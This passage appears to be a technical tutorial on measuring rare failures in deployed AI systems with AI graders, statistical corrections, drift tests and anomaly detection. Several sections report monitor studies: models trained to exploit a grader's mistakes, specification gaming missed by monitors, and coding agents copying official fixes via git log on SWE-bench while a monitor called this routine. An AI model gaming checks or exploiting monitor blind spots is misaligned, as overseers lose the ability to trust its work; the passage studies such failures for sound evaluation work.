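An AI grader could read all 1,000,000 conversations in the running example every day. For a common failure, it can take over most of the labelling. But if a failure occurs in only one conversation out of 10,000, the grader's false alarms will outnumber the real failures unless it is extremely accurate. People then still have to estimate the failure rate, and the grader mainly helps them choose which conversations to read.

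To set up a grader, the operator writes a prompt containing the policy, the case and the required form of the verdict. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt to check whether an agent in a simulated airline booking system obeyed its rules. It contained the text of one rule, the relevant part of the conversation, and what the agent's tools (such as flight search) had returned. The language model had to judge only whether the agent had complied, regardless of what the user was doing, and answer with one of two labels and a one-sentence reason. Some operators also ask for a confidence level or quoted evidence.

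A grader can detect a problem that its scoring categories don't record properly. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its grader could mark a conversation down for misreading the customer's intent, poor brand voice or poor personalisation. In 220 generated test conversations, the grader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of these described trouble with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. The grader had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. None of the notes counted against a release, because the company's pass-or-fail check covered only crashes and a few fixed tests. The check flagged nothing in one batch of 100 conversations where people confirmed 23 defects.

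### Small error rates and rare failures

Suppose the grader in the running example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 sound conversations. Its precision is therefore about 8%, since only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are real failures. An operator who reported the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would get 0.109%, nearly 11 times the true 0.01%.

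Nearly all of this error comes from false positives. If the grader caught every failure, the count would rise only from 1,090 to 1,100. Dobi and colleagues therefore prioritize a low false positive rate when they tune the prompts of Pinterest's grader, while keeping recall above a minimum.

The raw count can still help staff spot changes. If the number of failures doubled, the grader would flag about 8,260 conversations a week instead of 7,630, and chance would typically make two weeks differ by only about 130. However, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109% would produce the same increase. To tell the two apart, staff could read 500 flagged conversations from each week. Precision would have risen from 8% to about 15% if failures had doubled, and would have fallen slightly if the false positive rate had risen. Dobi and colleagues also treat sudden rises as suspect, so they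 rerun the grader on the same items and have experts review the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

### Correcting the measured rate

If the operator knows how often the grader errs, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the grader's recall and f its false positive rate. The grader flags a share r of the failures and a share f of everything else, so

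measured rate = r·θ + f·(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)·θ.

Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

The grader must do better than chance, meaning that r exceeds f. In the running example, the measured rate is 0.10899%, so the correction gives (0.0010899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which matches the true rate of 0.01%.

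If the operator wrongly believes that f is 0.11%, the numerator becomes 0.0010899 − 0.0011, which is negative, and the corrected rate is about −0.001%, or minus 11 failures a day. If the operator instead believes that f is 0.09%, the estimate is about 211 failures a day. An error of 0.01 percentage points in f moves the estimate by more than the entire failure rate. Errors in recall matter far less. If the operator wrongly puts r at 80%, the estimate is about 113 failures a day.

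For the estimate of 100 failures a day to have a standard error of 50, the standard error of f has to be about 0.0045 percentage points. That takes roughly 494,000 labelled sound conversations, or 247 days of the staff's work. Reducing the standard error of the daily estimate to 20 would take about 3.1 million. But staff who had read 494,000 randomly drawn conversations could estimate daily failures without the grader, using only the failures they had found, with a standard error of about 14.

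Most teams check a grader on far fewer cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points, and its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The correction then works only if the measured rate is at least 3.2%, and the study sets the estimate to zero when the rate is lower. The grader in the running example, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would most likely make no mistakes on 94 sound cases. An operator who then took f to be zero would report about 1,200 failures a day. By the rule of three, 94 cases without a mistake show only that f is below about 3%.

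Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether language models recommend titles missing from a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film data, one of the grader's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Setting a negative result to zero hides a sign that the correction may be unreliable. It also biases an average over many days upwards, because it raises only the lowest estimates.

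The labels used to measure r and f must come from the same probability sample as the estimate, with the same weights. This is because f is an average over all conversations, and a grader's false positive rate can vary a lot by topic. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily false alarms come from 10,000 conversations about medicines, so the false positive rate is 5% there and about 0.05% elsewhere. A validation set with no conversations about medicines would put f at about 0.05%, and the corrected estimate would be about 650 failures a day. If half the validation set were conversations about medicines, f would come out at about 2.5% and the corrected estimate would be negative. Pinterest's human checks avoid this problem because they use part of the same daily sample.

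A grader's error rates can also change when the operator replaces the model being graded. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's r − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler measured the error rates on one model and reused them for both, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An operator who upgrades its assistant but keeps the old values of r and f risks the same mistake.

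Fiedler recommends checking that r − f is large before trusting any corrected figure, since the correction divides by it. This check is sensible but insufficient for rare failures. In the running example, r − f is a high 0.90, but the correction is still very unstable. The ratio of f to the measured rate is more informative here, and in the example it is 92%. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once f exceeds roughly a tenth of that rate.

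### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating r and f separately. People label a random sample of the log, then use the average difference between their labels and the grader's verdicts on that sample to correct the grader's failure rate for the whole log. Li and colleagues' estimator corrects a model's predictions in a similar way, but here the differences need no weights because the sample is a plain random one. If the grader flags 30% of all conversations, but people find 5 percentage points fewer failures than the grader in the random sample, the estimate is 25%.

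*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general form with a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (average verdict on the unlabelled cases) + average of (label − λ × verdict) on the labelled cases.

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the grader's bias cancels because it enters the estimate once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A suitable λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

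The plain version has no such guarantee, and in the running example it does worse than using human labels alone. A random sample of 2,000 conversations contains about two false alarms from the grader, and each one moves the estimate by 500 failures a day. The standard error is about 711, compared with 224 for human labels alone, so adding the grader multiplies the variance by ten.

The best λ here is about 0.083, very close to the grader's precision, so each flag in effect counts as a twelfth of a failure. The standard error is then about 215, which would save the staff about 150 of their 2,000 labels. When the unlabelled log is much larger than the labelled part, the share of labels saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. The table shows how this share depends on the false positive rate if recall stays at 90%. The last two columns give the variance as a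 multiple of the variance from human labels alone.

| False positive rate | Flags per day | Precision | Plain version (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 10 | 0.93 |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.19 |

When a failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 sound conversations to save most of the human labels. If a tenth of conversations were failures, the original grader, which wrongly flags one in 1,000 sound conversations, would save 88% of the labels.

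Even when outcomes are common, an AI grader may not save many human labels, because it also has to agree with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred in 39,716 comparisons, and it matched the human choice 68% of the time. If each side won about half of the comparisons, that match rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would save only about 13% of the labels.

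An operator can rarely calculate the best λ from a small random sample, because most days' samples contain no failures. It is easier to label some flagged conversations and estimate λ from the precision of the flags. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier labels do not influence which cases people label next, although newer versions allow such influence.

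For rare failures, the grader is more useful as a risk score for weighted sampling. If staff read about 170 of the 1,090 flagged conversations and about 1,830 of the others, and weight the results, the standard error falls to about 77. It was 119 with the cruder score in the previous section and 215 with prediction-powered inference on a random sample.

### How accurate are graders?

In a check by Mishra and colleagues, an AI grader flagged far more violations than people did. The grader judged four of the booking agent's 20 rules, the ones that seemed to need some interpretation. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of the same cases by hand and disagreed with each other on only one. The grader flagged 77% of the other 207 as violations, while the people flagged 20%. It made 38 correct flags and 121 false ones, and missed four violations. Its recall of 90% equals that of the grader in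 the running example, but its false positive rate was 73%. It agreed with the people on about 40% of the cases, and a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 80%.

Precision was 65% for the rule that the agent should mention premium options, but 18% for the rule against revealing internal pricing and 12% for the rule about suggesting return flights. It was zero for the most serious of the four rules, which required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Before the human check, Mishra and colleagues had tested only whether the grader gave the same label when run again. It did so more than 90% of the time, so a grader's consistency evidently doesn't show that its labels are correct.

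These rates probably would not hold in live traffic. The conversations came from tests designed to provoke violations, and some of the models writing them had been rewarded in training whenever the grader flagged a violation. This training can teach a model to seek out the grader's mistakes. With one training method, flags for unconfirmed changes rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed software rule that compared the agent's actions with the conversation confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues then replaced the grader with fixed rules for all four policies. This is a good option when a failure leaves a clear trace in the log, though they note that such rules may miss violations that depend on meaning.

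*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them misbehaviour and half sound answers to the same requests. The misbehaviour included safety violations, sycophancy (giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how the work is assessed). Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

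Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When Yang and colleagues required Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed 7% of the misbehaviour instead of 15%, but wrongly flagged 58% of the sound cases instead of 36%. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Qwen3-14B, however, improved on both measures, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%.

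Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 constructed examples to test whether it would learn to recognise kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on. Training on insecure code reduced the share of insecure code it missed from 59% to zero. But after training on the full set of examples, which did not include specification gaming, it missed 70% of specification gaming cases, up from 49% before any training.

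The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest what went wrong. Before training, it caught 57% of the specification gaming in code and wrongly flagged 47% of the sound cases. After training on insecure code, it caught 10% and wrongly flagged 1%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 10 percentage points, so the training had made the model more reluctant to flag anything without making it better at telling gaming from honest work. Training on sycophantic answers to questions carried over somewhat to specification gaming in question answering, where it cut the same model's misses from 37% to 12% but raised false alarms from 13% to 21%. An operator who trains a grader on invented failures should therefore test it on kinds of failure that were not in its training, and measure both misses and false alarms.

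Pinterest's AI graders did much better. Dobi and colleagues report that, on test sets labelled by policy experts, the graders' accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' in relative terms, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5%. These are the company's own figures. A panel of three language models voting together closed most of the remaining gap to a single human reviewer.

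Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. A Pinterest grader compares one image or video and its text with one detailed policy. Whether a booking agent had permission to change a flight depends on the order of events across several messages and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that automated checks on their ordering agent caught faults within a single reply more often than faults that were only visible across several turns. *AutoMonitor-Bench* used prompts about misbehaviour in general, with no specific policy, and its sound cases were deliberately close matches for the bad ones.

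Pinterest launches a grader only after comparing it with the majority vote of three human reviewers. But a good score on a test set does not show that a grader can measure rare failures. If half the cases in a test set are violations, two graders with 90% recall and false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% would have F1 scores that differ by less than 0.5%. In the running example, however, the first would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and the second about 10,000.

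## Can a decline in quality be detected before labels arrive?

An operator can detect some declines before labels arrive if they show up in the system's inputs or outputs. Labels can arrive months late, but the system logs inputs, outputs and any confidence scores immediately. Methods that use only this information require assumptions about what has changed, and they have difficulty detecting a failure that affects 0.01% of traffic unless the operator already knows which traffic to check.

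### Changes in inputs and changes in the right answer

Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the right answer to the same input concept shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model that predicts sepsis. Covariate shift occurs if a hospital starts treating patients much older than those in the model's training data. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children causes concept shift, because a child with the same record now has a higher risk. Some shifts do no damage. If the patient population shifts towards young adults, whose risk is lower and easier to predict, the hospital has no reason to retrain the model.

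A two-line example shows that a method without labels can miss concept shift completely:

- In March, customers ask how long they have to return a purchase, the assistant answers 30 days, and the policy is 30 days.
- In April, customers ask the same questions, the assistant gives the same answers, and the policy is 14 days.

The two months produce the same log, so any procedure that reads only the log is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of months like March, it also detects the problem in 5% of months like April. More traffic doesn't help, and neither does an AI grader whose prompt still contains the old policy. The operator needs information from outside the log, such as fresh labels or a notice that the policy has changed.

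*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a similar case, in which the inputs stay the same while random errors corrupt the labels. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), a method that uses no labels may be justified if the operator has verified what kind of shift has occurred. If inputs and answers can change together in any way, the operator needs a labelled sample of the new cases.

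Old labels can still predict part of a decline. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard formula that splits the change in a model's average error in two. Let Z₀(x) be the expected error on input x before the change and Z₁(x) the expected error afterwards, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new inputs. Then

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

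The bracketed expression applies the old error rates to the new mix of inputs, so the operator can estimate it from old labels and new inputs. The last term is the effect of concept shift, and estimating it requires new labels.

Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of legal questions and 1% of all others, and legal questions rise from 5% to 15% of traffic. The operator can calculate the same day that the overall failure rate should rise from 1.45% to 2.35%. If a new law also raises the failure rate on legal questions to 30%, the true overall rate is 5.35%. The operator would not learn of the extra 3 percentage points until somebody labelled new legal questions. The calculation also requires old labels for every kind of input that now arrives.

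### Comparing recent traffic with a reference set

A two-sample test compares recent cases with a reference set from a period when the system worked acceptably. One common measure of the difference between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a family of functions that each assign a number to a case. Each function has an average over the recent cases and an average over the reference cases, and the MMD is the largest difference between these two averages for any function in the family.

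For conversations, the software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. If recent traffic contains more questions about tax, a function that is high near tax questions and low elsewhere will have a higher average than before. For a widely used family of functions, the software can compute the MMD without trying each function, because the square of the MMD equals the average similarity between pairs of recent cases, plus the average similarity between pairs of reference cases, minus twice the average similarity between a recent case and a reference case.

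Two random samples always differ a little, so the operator needs to know how much difference to expect by chance. The software mixes the recent and reference cases, splits them at random, and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is larger than 950 of the shuffled values, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. Another test trains a classifier to tell recent cases from reference cases and checks whether it does better than guessing. Either test can also run on the deployed system's outputs, such as the assistant's replies or a classifier's predicted categories.

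Drift tests flag harmless changes because they measure only whether the data differ. An advertising campaign that brings in customers with easy questions would trigger one. With a million conversations a day, the difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday might too. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated the problem with American data on medical spending by changing the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction ranges were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. A standard drift monitor raised an alarm after the change, even though the ranges then contained the true value more often than before.

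### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each prediction. If the confidences are well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the average confidence on live cases estimates the live accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that is less sensitive to the exact confidence values. The operator picks a confidence threshold using labelled old data, then uses the share of live cases above it as the estimated accuracy.

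Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled cases, and the operator sets the threshold so that 900 cases lie above it. Of those 900, 40 are wrong, and of the 100 below, 40 are right. The threshold misjudges these 80 cases, but the errors cancel in the total. If 850 of the next 1,000 live cases lie above the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

Now suppose 300 of 1,000 live cases concern a new product, about which the classifier is confident but often wrong. Its confidence is above the threshold in 285 of these cases, but it gets only 150 of the 300 right. The other 700 cases behave as before, with 630 above the threshold and 630 right answers. The estimated accuracy is (630 + 285)/1,000, or 91.5%, while the true accuracy is (630 + 150)/1,000, or 78%. Both were 90% before the new product appeared, so the operator would see a slight improvement when accuracy had fallen by 12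 percentage points.

Confidence-based accuracy estimates often become less reliable when live data differ from the training data, which is when operators most need them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that detectors tend to become overconfident when live radar echoes differ from the training data, so average confidence overstates accuracy. The warning also applies to average thresholded confidence (ATC), because the link between confidence and error may not carry over to live data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that both calibration and confidence-based accuracy estimates get worse under shift.

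Failures are also so rare that, on most days, a random sample from the running example contains none to set the threshold with.

### Checking whether models disagree

Disagreement methods use the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. These models mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs but may differ on inputs the training data did not cover, where the deployed model's answer depends partly on chance in training. An earlier method, Detectron, retrains models during live use to disagree with the deployed model on new inputs while still agreeing with it on the training data. It is effective, but it requires the operator to keep the training data, which privacy rules may forbid in a hospital.

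Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) avoids the retraining. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages.

1. **Train.** The operator trains a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the scores for each category, instead of one fixed set of scores. The deployed model's answer is the category with the highest average probability. Random draws from the distribution supply alternative answers.
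2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a batch of old inputs that it did not use in training and generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set, it calculates the share of inputs on which the alternative differs from the deployed model, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which shows how large the maximum disagreement usually gets when nothing has changed.
3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the maximum disagreement for a batch of live inputs in the same way. For a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm when the result is among the top 10% of the calibration values.

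Neither calibration nor live use needs labels. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which accuracy is known to fall on new cases. The first contains heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new cases are patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the new cases come from CIFAR-10.1, a later imitation of it. The third is Camelyon17, a set of lymph node tissue images, and the new cases come from a hospital that was absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage of batches with reduced accuracy that each method detected at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%. The last two columns show results for two-sample tests.

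| Data | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | MMD with a learned similarity measure | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69 | 82 | 27 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 24 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74 | 83 | 5 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 | 97 | 42 | 11 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99 | 96 | 69 | 59 |

With 200 cases per batch, D3M detected the decline at least 99% of the time on all three. The CIFAR-10.1 rows show the opposite problem to the harmless alarms above, a real decline that tests can miss. The classifier's accuracy had dropped, but the new photographs look so much like the old ones that, with 50 cases per batch, both two-sample tests did no better than random alarms.

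D3M's figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected decline, and an operator can't do that before a decline has happened. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on unseen old data, and counted only those runs, but an operator could apply the same check before release. Even among these runs, results on the heart data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

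Nguyen and colleagues used a fourth dataset, covering more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, to test whether D3M avoids false alarms. A model trained on earlier records to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell sharply, and every method they compared detected the decline. This was an easy test, since the death rate was more than nine times as high in the older group as in the younger one.

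The theory behind D3M is weaker than the experiments. It covers an idealised version for two categories that searches every model with a low error on the old data. To show that disagreement implies decline, the proof makes three assumptions:

- The right answer to each input stays the same.
- The inputs shift by at most κ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of inputs.
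- Disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε bounds the models' error on old data.

The last two conditions conflict unless κ and ε are both zero. The inputs on which two models disagree are themselves a set of inputs, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. The reverse argument is sound. If the right answers stay the same and the deployed model gets worse, a model that always gives the right answer will disagree with it more often than before. An operator should treat an alarm as a reason to label some cases, because the deployed model may be right where the alternatives are wrong.

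Nguyen and colleagues identify one situation in which even the idealised version fails. If the alternative models can disagree with the deployed model as much on old inputs as on new ones, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate however many cases arrive. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives match it on the old data. D3M would also miss the failure in the refund example, because it assumes that the right answers have not changed.

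### Testing every day

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, since 1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79. Over a year it produces about 18. A dashboard with 20 such tests produces one false alarm a day on average, and staff will soon stop looking at it. The operator could divide the 5% among a fixed number of tests, but with 365 daily tests, each would have a false alarm rate of 0.014% and little power to detect anything. The operator would also have to decide in advance when monitoring will end.

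Sequential tests limit the chance of ever having a false alarm by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by a factor for each new case. The software fixes the rule for calculating each factor before seeing the case, so that the factor averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever having a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

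The guarantee, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs. A gambler who starts with $1, never borrows, plays only fair games and stops on reaching $20 ends with at most $1 on average. If more than one gambler in 20 reached $20, the average would exceed $1. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

In a conformal martingale, the bets are on how strange each new case looks. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. The software gives each case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest reference cases. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of reference cases that are stranger. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After each case, Prinster and colleagues multiply the martingale by 1 + b(p − 0.5), where p is the p-value and the bet b is −1, 0 or 1. With b = −1,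 a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the martingale by 1.4 and one of 0.9 by 0.6. If drift made every p-value 0.1, a martingale starting at 1 would pass 20 on the ninth case.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software library that includes these tools. Its example sets α at 0.001, so it raises an alarm at a score of 1,000. The strangeness score determines which changes the test can detect. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a score based on inputs alone to detect covariate shift, so that test can run before labels arrive. Its test for concept shift uses a score that also needs the label, so it can't run until then.

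WATCH tracks both inputs and errors to avoid alarms about harmless shifts. One martingale tracks the inputs. When it detects a change, the software starts reweighting the labelled reference cases to resemble the new inputs. The main martingale tracks the model's errors on labelled live cases and raises an alarm only if they are still unusual after the reweighting. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, the likely cause is concept shift. If both rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to help.

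Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on concept shift in three datasets, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%. It needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average to detect the change, while an earlier sequential test that tracks how often prediction ranges miss the truth needed 537 to 803. Martingales without the reweighting were just as fast, so reweighting helps by preventing unnecessary alarms. But the main martingale can't react before the labels arrive, so if they take 30 days, its alarm comes at least 30 days after the change.

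Standard conformal martingales also weaken after a change, because they add new cases to the reference set and the new kind of case soon looks normal. A recent remedy keeps the reference set fixed. Its score must allow for the chance that the reference set is unrepresentative. The simplest allowance is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of reference cases and δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. With 1,000 reference cases and δ = 5%, the allowance is 0.043, and the score can be expected to grow only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that.

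Live systems usually run normally for a long time before something breaks, and a test that keeps betting during that time loses money it must win back. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial stake among many bettors that start at different times, so the one that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. In a test on photographs, 8,000 clean images came before a run of badly corrupted ones. The method typically needed 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, while the earlier fixed-reference method needed 245. The paper also proves that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change.

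An operator that can tolerate occasional false alarms can avoid this growing delay by limiting how often they occur instead. Prinster and colleagues also tested this kind of monitor, set to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. An operator that labels 2,000 conversations a day would get a false alarm at most once every ten days on average, but if the monitor reads all 1,000,000 daily conversations, there could be one every half hour.

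*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) calculates the exact probability of each new rank given the previous ones, and reports better detection than the earlier fixed-reference method. It also proves that the size of the reference set limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data. An operator should therefore save a large reference set while the system is known to work.

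### Rare failures and subgroups

A rare failure barely changes an average over all traffic. Suppose 5% of conversations in the running example have some defect, and one rare failure rises tenfold, from 100 a day to 1,000. The overall defect rate goes from 5% to 5.09%. With 2,000 random labels, the standard error of the daily rate is about 0.49 percentage points, more than five times the change. Even with a perfect label for every conversation, a doubling of the failure would move the rate by 0.01 points, about half the typical daily variation due to chance.

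Drift tests on the whole stream have the same problem. Suppose a new failure appears in 0.01% of conversations, and each one looks stranger than anything in the reference set. The average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.49995. The operator would need about 740 million reference conversations, or two years of traffic, to make the simple allowance above smaller than that shift. A test that bets only on extremely small p-values would do better, and operators can also search for strange conversations individually.

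Monitoring by subgroup can make the change visible. Suppose 80 of the 100 daily failures occur in the 10,000 Portuguese conversations, and those failures double to 160 a day. If staff take half their labels from Portuguese conversations, they should find 112 failures a week in them instead of 56. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 13. If staff spread all their labels at random over the whole traffic, they should find 2.5 failures a week instead of 1.4, a difference too small to notice.

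But the operator has to know to look at Portuguese. With 100 subgroups of equal size, the same staff could label 20 conversations a day in each. A separate daily test at the 5% level in every group would give five false alarms a day on average. With sequential tests, the operator can keep the total chance of any false alarm at 5% by raising the alarm threshold in each group from 20 to 2,000. The drift that took nine cases to detect in the earlier example would then take 23, which is a small delay if the group gets enough traffic.

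Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method for cases where the operator doesn't know which group to watch. In their example, a model predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, but the small overall difference may hide serious harm to some patients. SHIFT searches for any sufficiently large subgroup in which the error has risen by more than a set tolerance, and tests covariate shift and concept shift separately. If it finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for variables that could explain the rise.

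SHIFT resembles MMD but divides the difference by the size of the affected group. If errors rise by 50 percentage points in 1% of traffic, an MMD calculated on the errors is only about 0.5 points, while SHIFT's measure is 50. SHIFT's first stage tests only whether such a group exists, which takes less data than identifying exactly who belongs to it. The test for concept shift still needs new labels.

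The operator must choose the smallest group and the smallest rise that matter before running SHIFT, because staff who get alarms about trivial changes learn to ignore alarms. If the minimum group size is 5% of traffic, the search will exclude the Portuguese conversations, which make up 1%.

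## How do operators find failures that nobody has described yet?

An AI grader or a fixed rule finds mainly the failures its author described. To find others, operators search the log for single cases that look unusual, or for groups of cases that are new, growing or more common in one version of the system than in another. A person then reads the results and decides which are failures.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a grader missing a failure that had not been described to it. On SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents fix real software bugs, some agents used the command git log, which lists recorded changes to the code, to find and copy the official fix. The researchers showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged the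 same command after the researchers described the trick.

That result covers one command and one model, and a broad instruction sometimes works much better. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was told to look for cheating in general and was told that editing the tests was never acceptable. It caught 86% of the cheating runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. Editing a test to make it pass is easier to recognise as cheating than running git log, which honest programmers do all the time. A grader can also notice a fault and have nowhere to record it, as happened with the coffee-ordering agent's shopping cart faults.

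### Scoring single cases

Anomaly detection measures how far each case lies from normal ones. The software turns every case into an embedding, compares it with the same kind of reference set that drift tests use, and sends the farthest cases to staff.

Plain distance is a poor measure because some of the numbers in an embedding vary more than others, and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both. If x is the embedding of the new case and μ is the average embedding of the N reference cases, then

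D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ), where S = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where normal cases vary a lot and magnifies them where normal cases hardly vary.

Suppose an agent's runs are described by two numbers, command count and running time, with a correlation of 0.9. A run that is two standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 4.2. A run with the same number of commands but a running time two standard deviations below average has a D² of 80. Both runs are equally far from the average when distance is measured in standard deviations without accounting for the correlation, but the second has a much larger D² because it breaks the usual pattern of more commands taking more time.

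If the reference cases fall into known categories, the software calculates an average for each category and measures how far a new case is from the nearest average. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies this version to text. Mahalanobis scores are among the most effective ways to detect unfamiliar inputs on large image tests. However, Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that results vary widely with the model that supplies the embeddings. Scaling every embedding to the same length improved the score consistently across 44 models.

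The score makes two kinds of error. It flags unusual cases that are perfectly sound, and it misses failures that look ordinary.

In the running example, staff could use a day's 2,000 labels on the farthest conversations. Many would probably be in rare languages or contain long pasted documents, and the assistant may have handled most of them well. If 10 of the day's 100 failures were among them, precision would be only 0.5%, but staff would find 50 times as many failures as by reading at random. But if the failure is quoting a refund deadline of 30 days instead of 14, the wrong reply has almost the same embedding as the right one, so staff might find no more than the 0.2 failures a day they would find by reading at random.

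Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the second error with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs, which were not in its training data, using the Mahalanobis distance. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its embeddings of the two overlapped.

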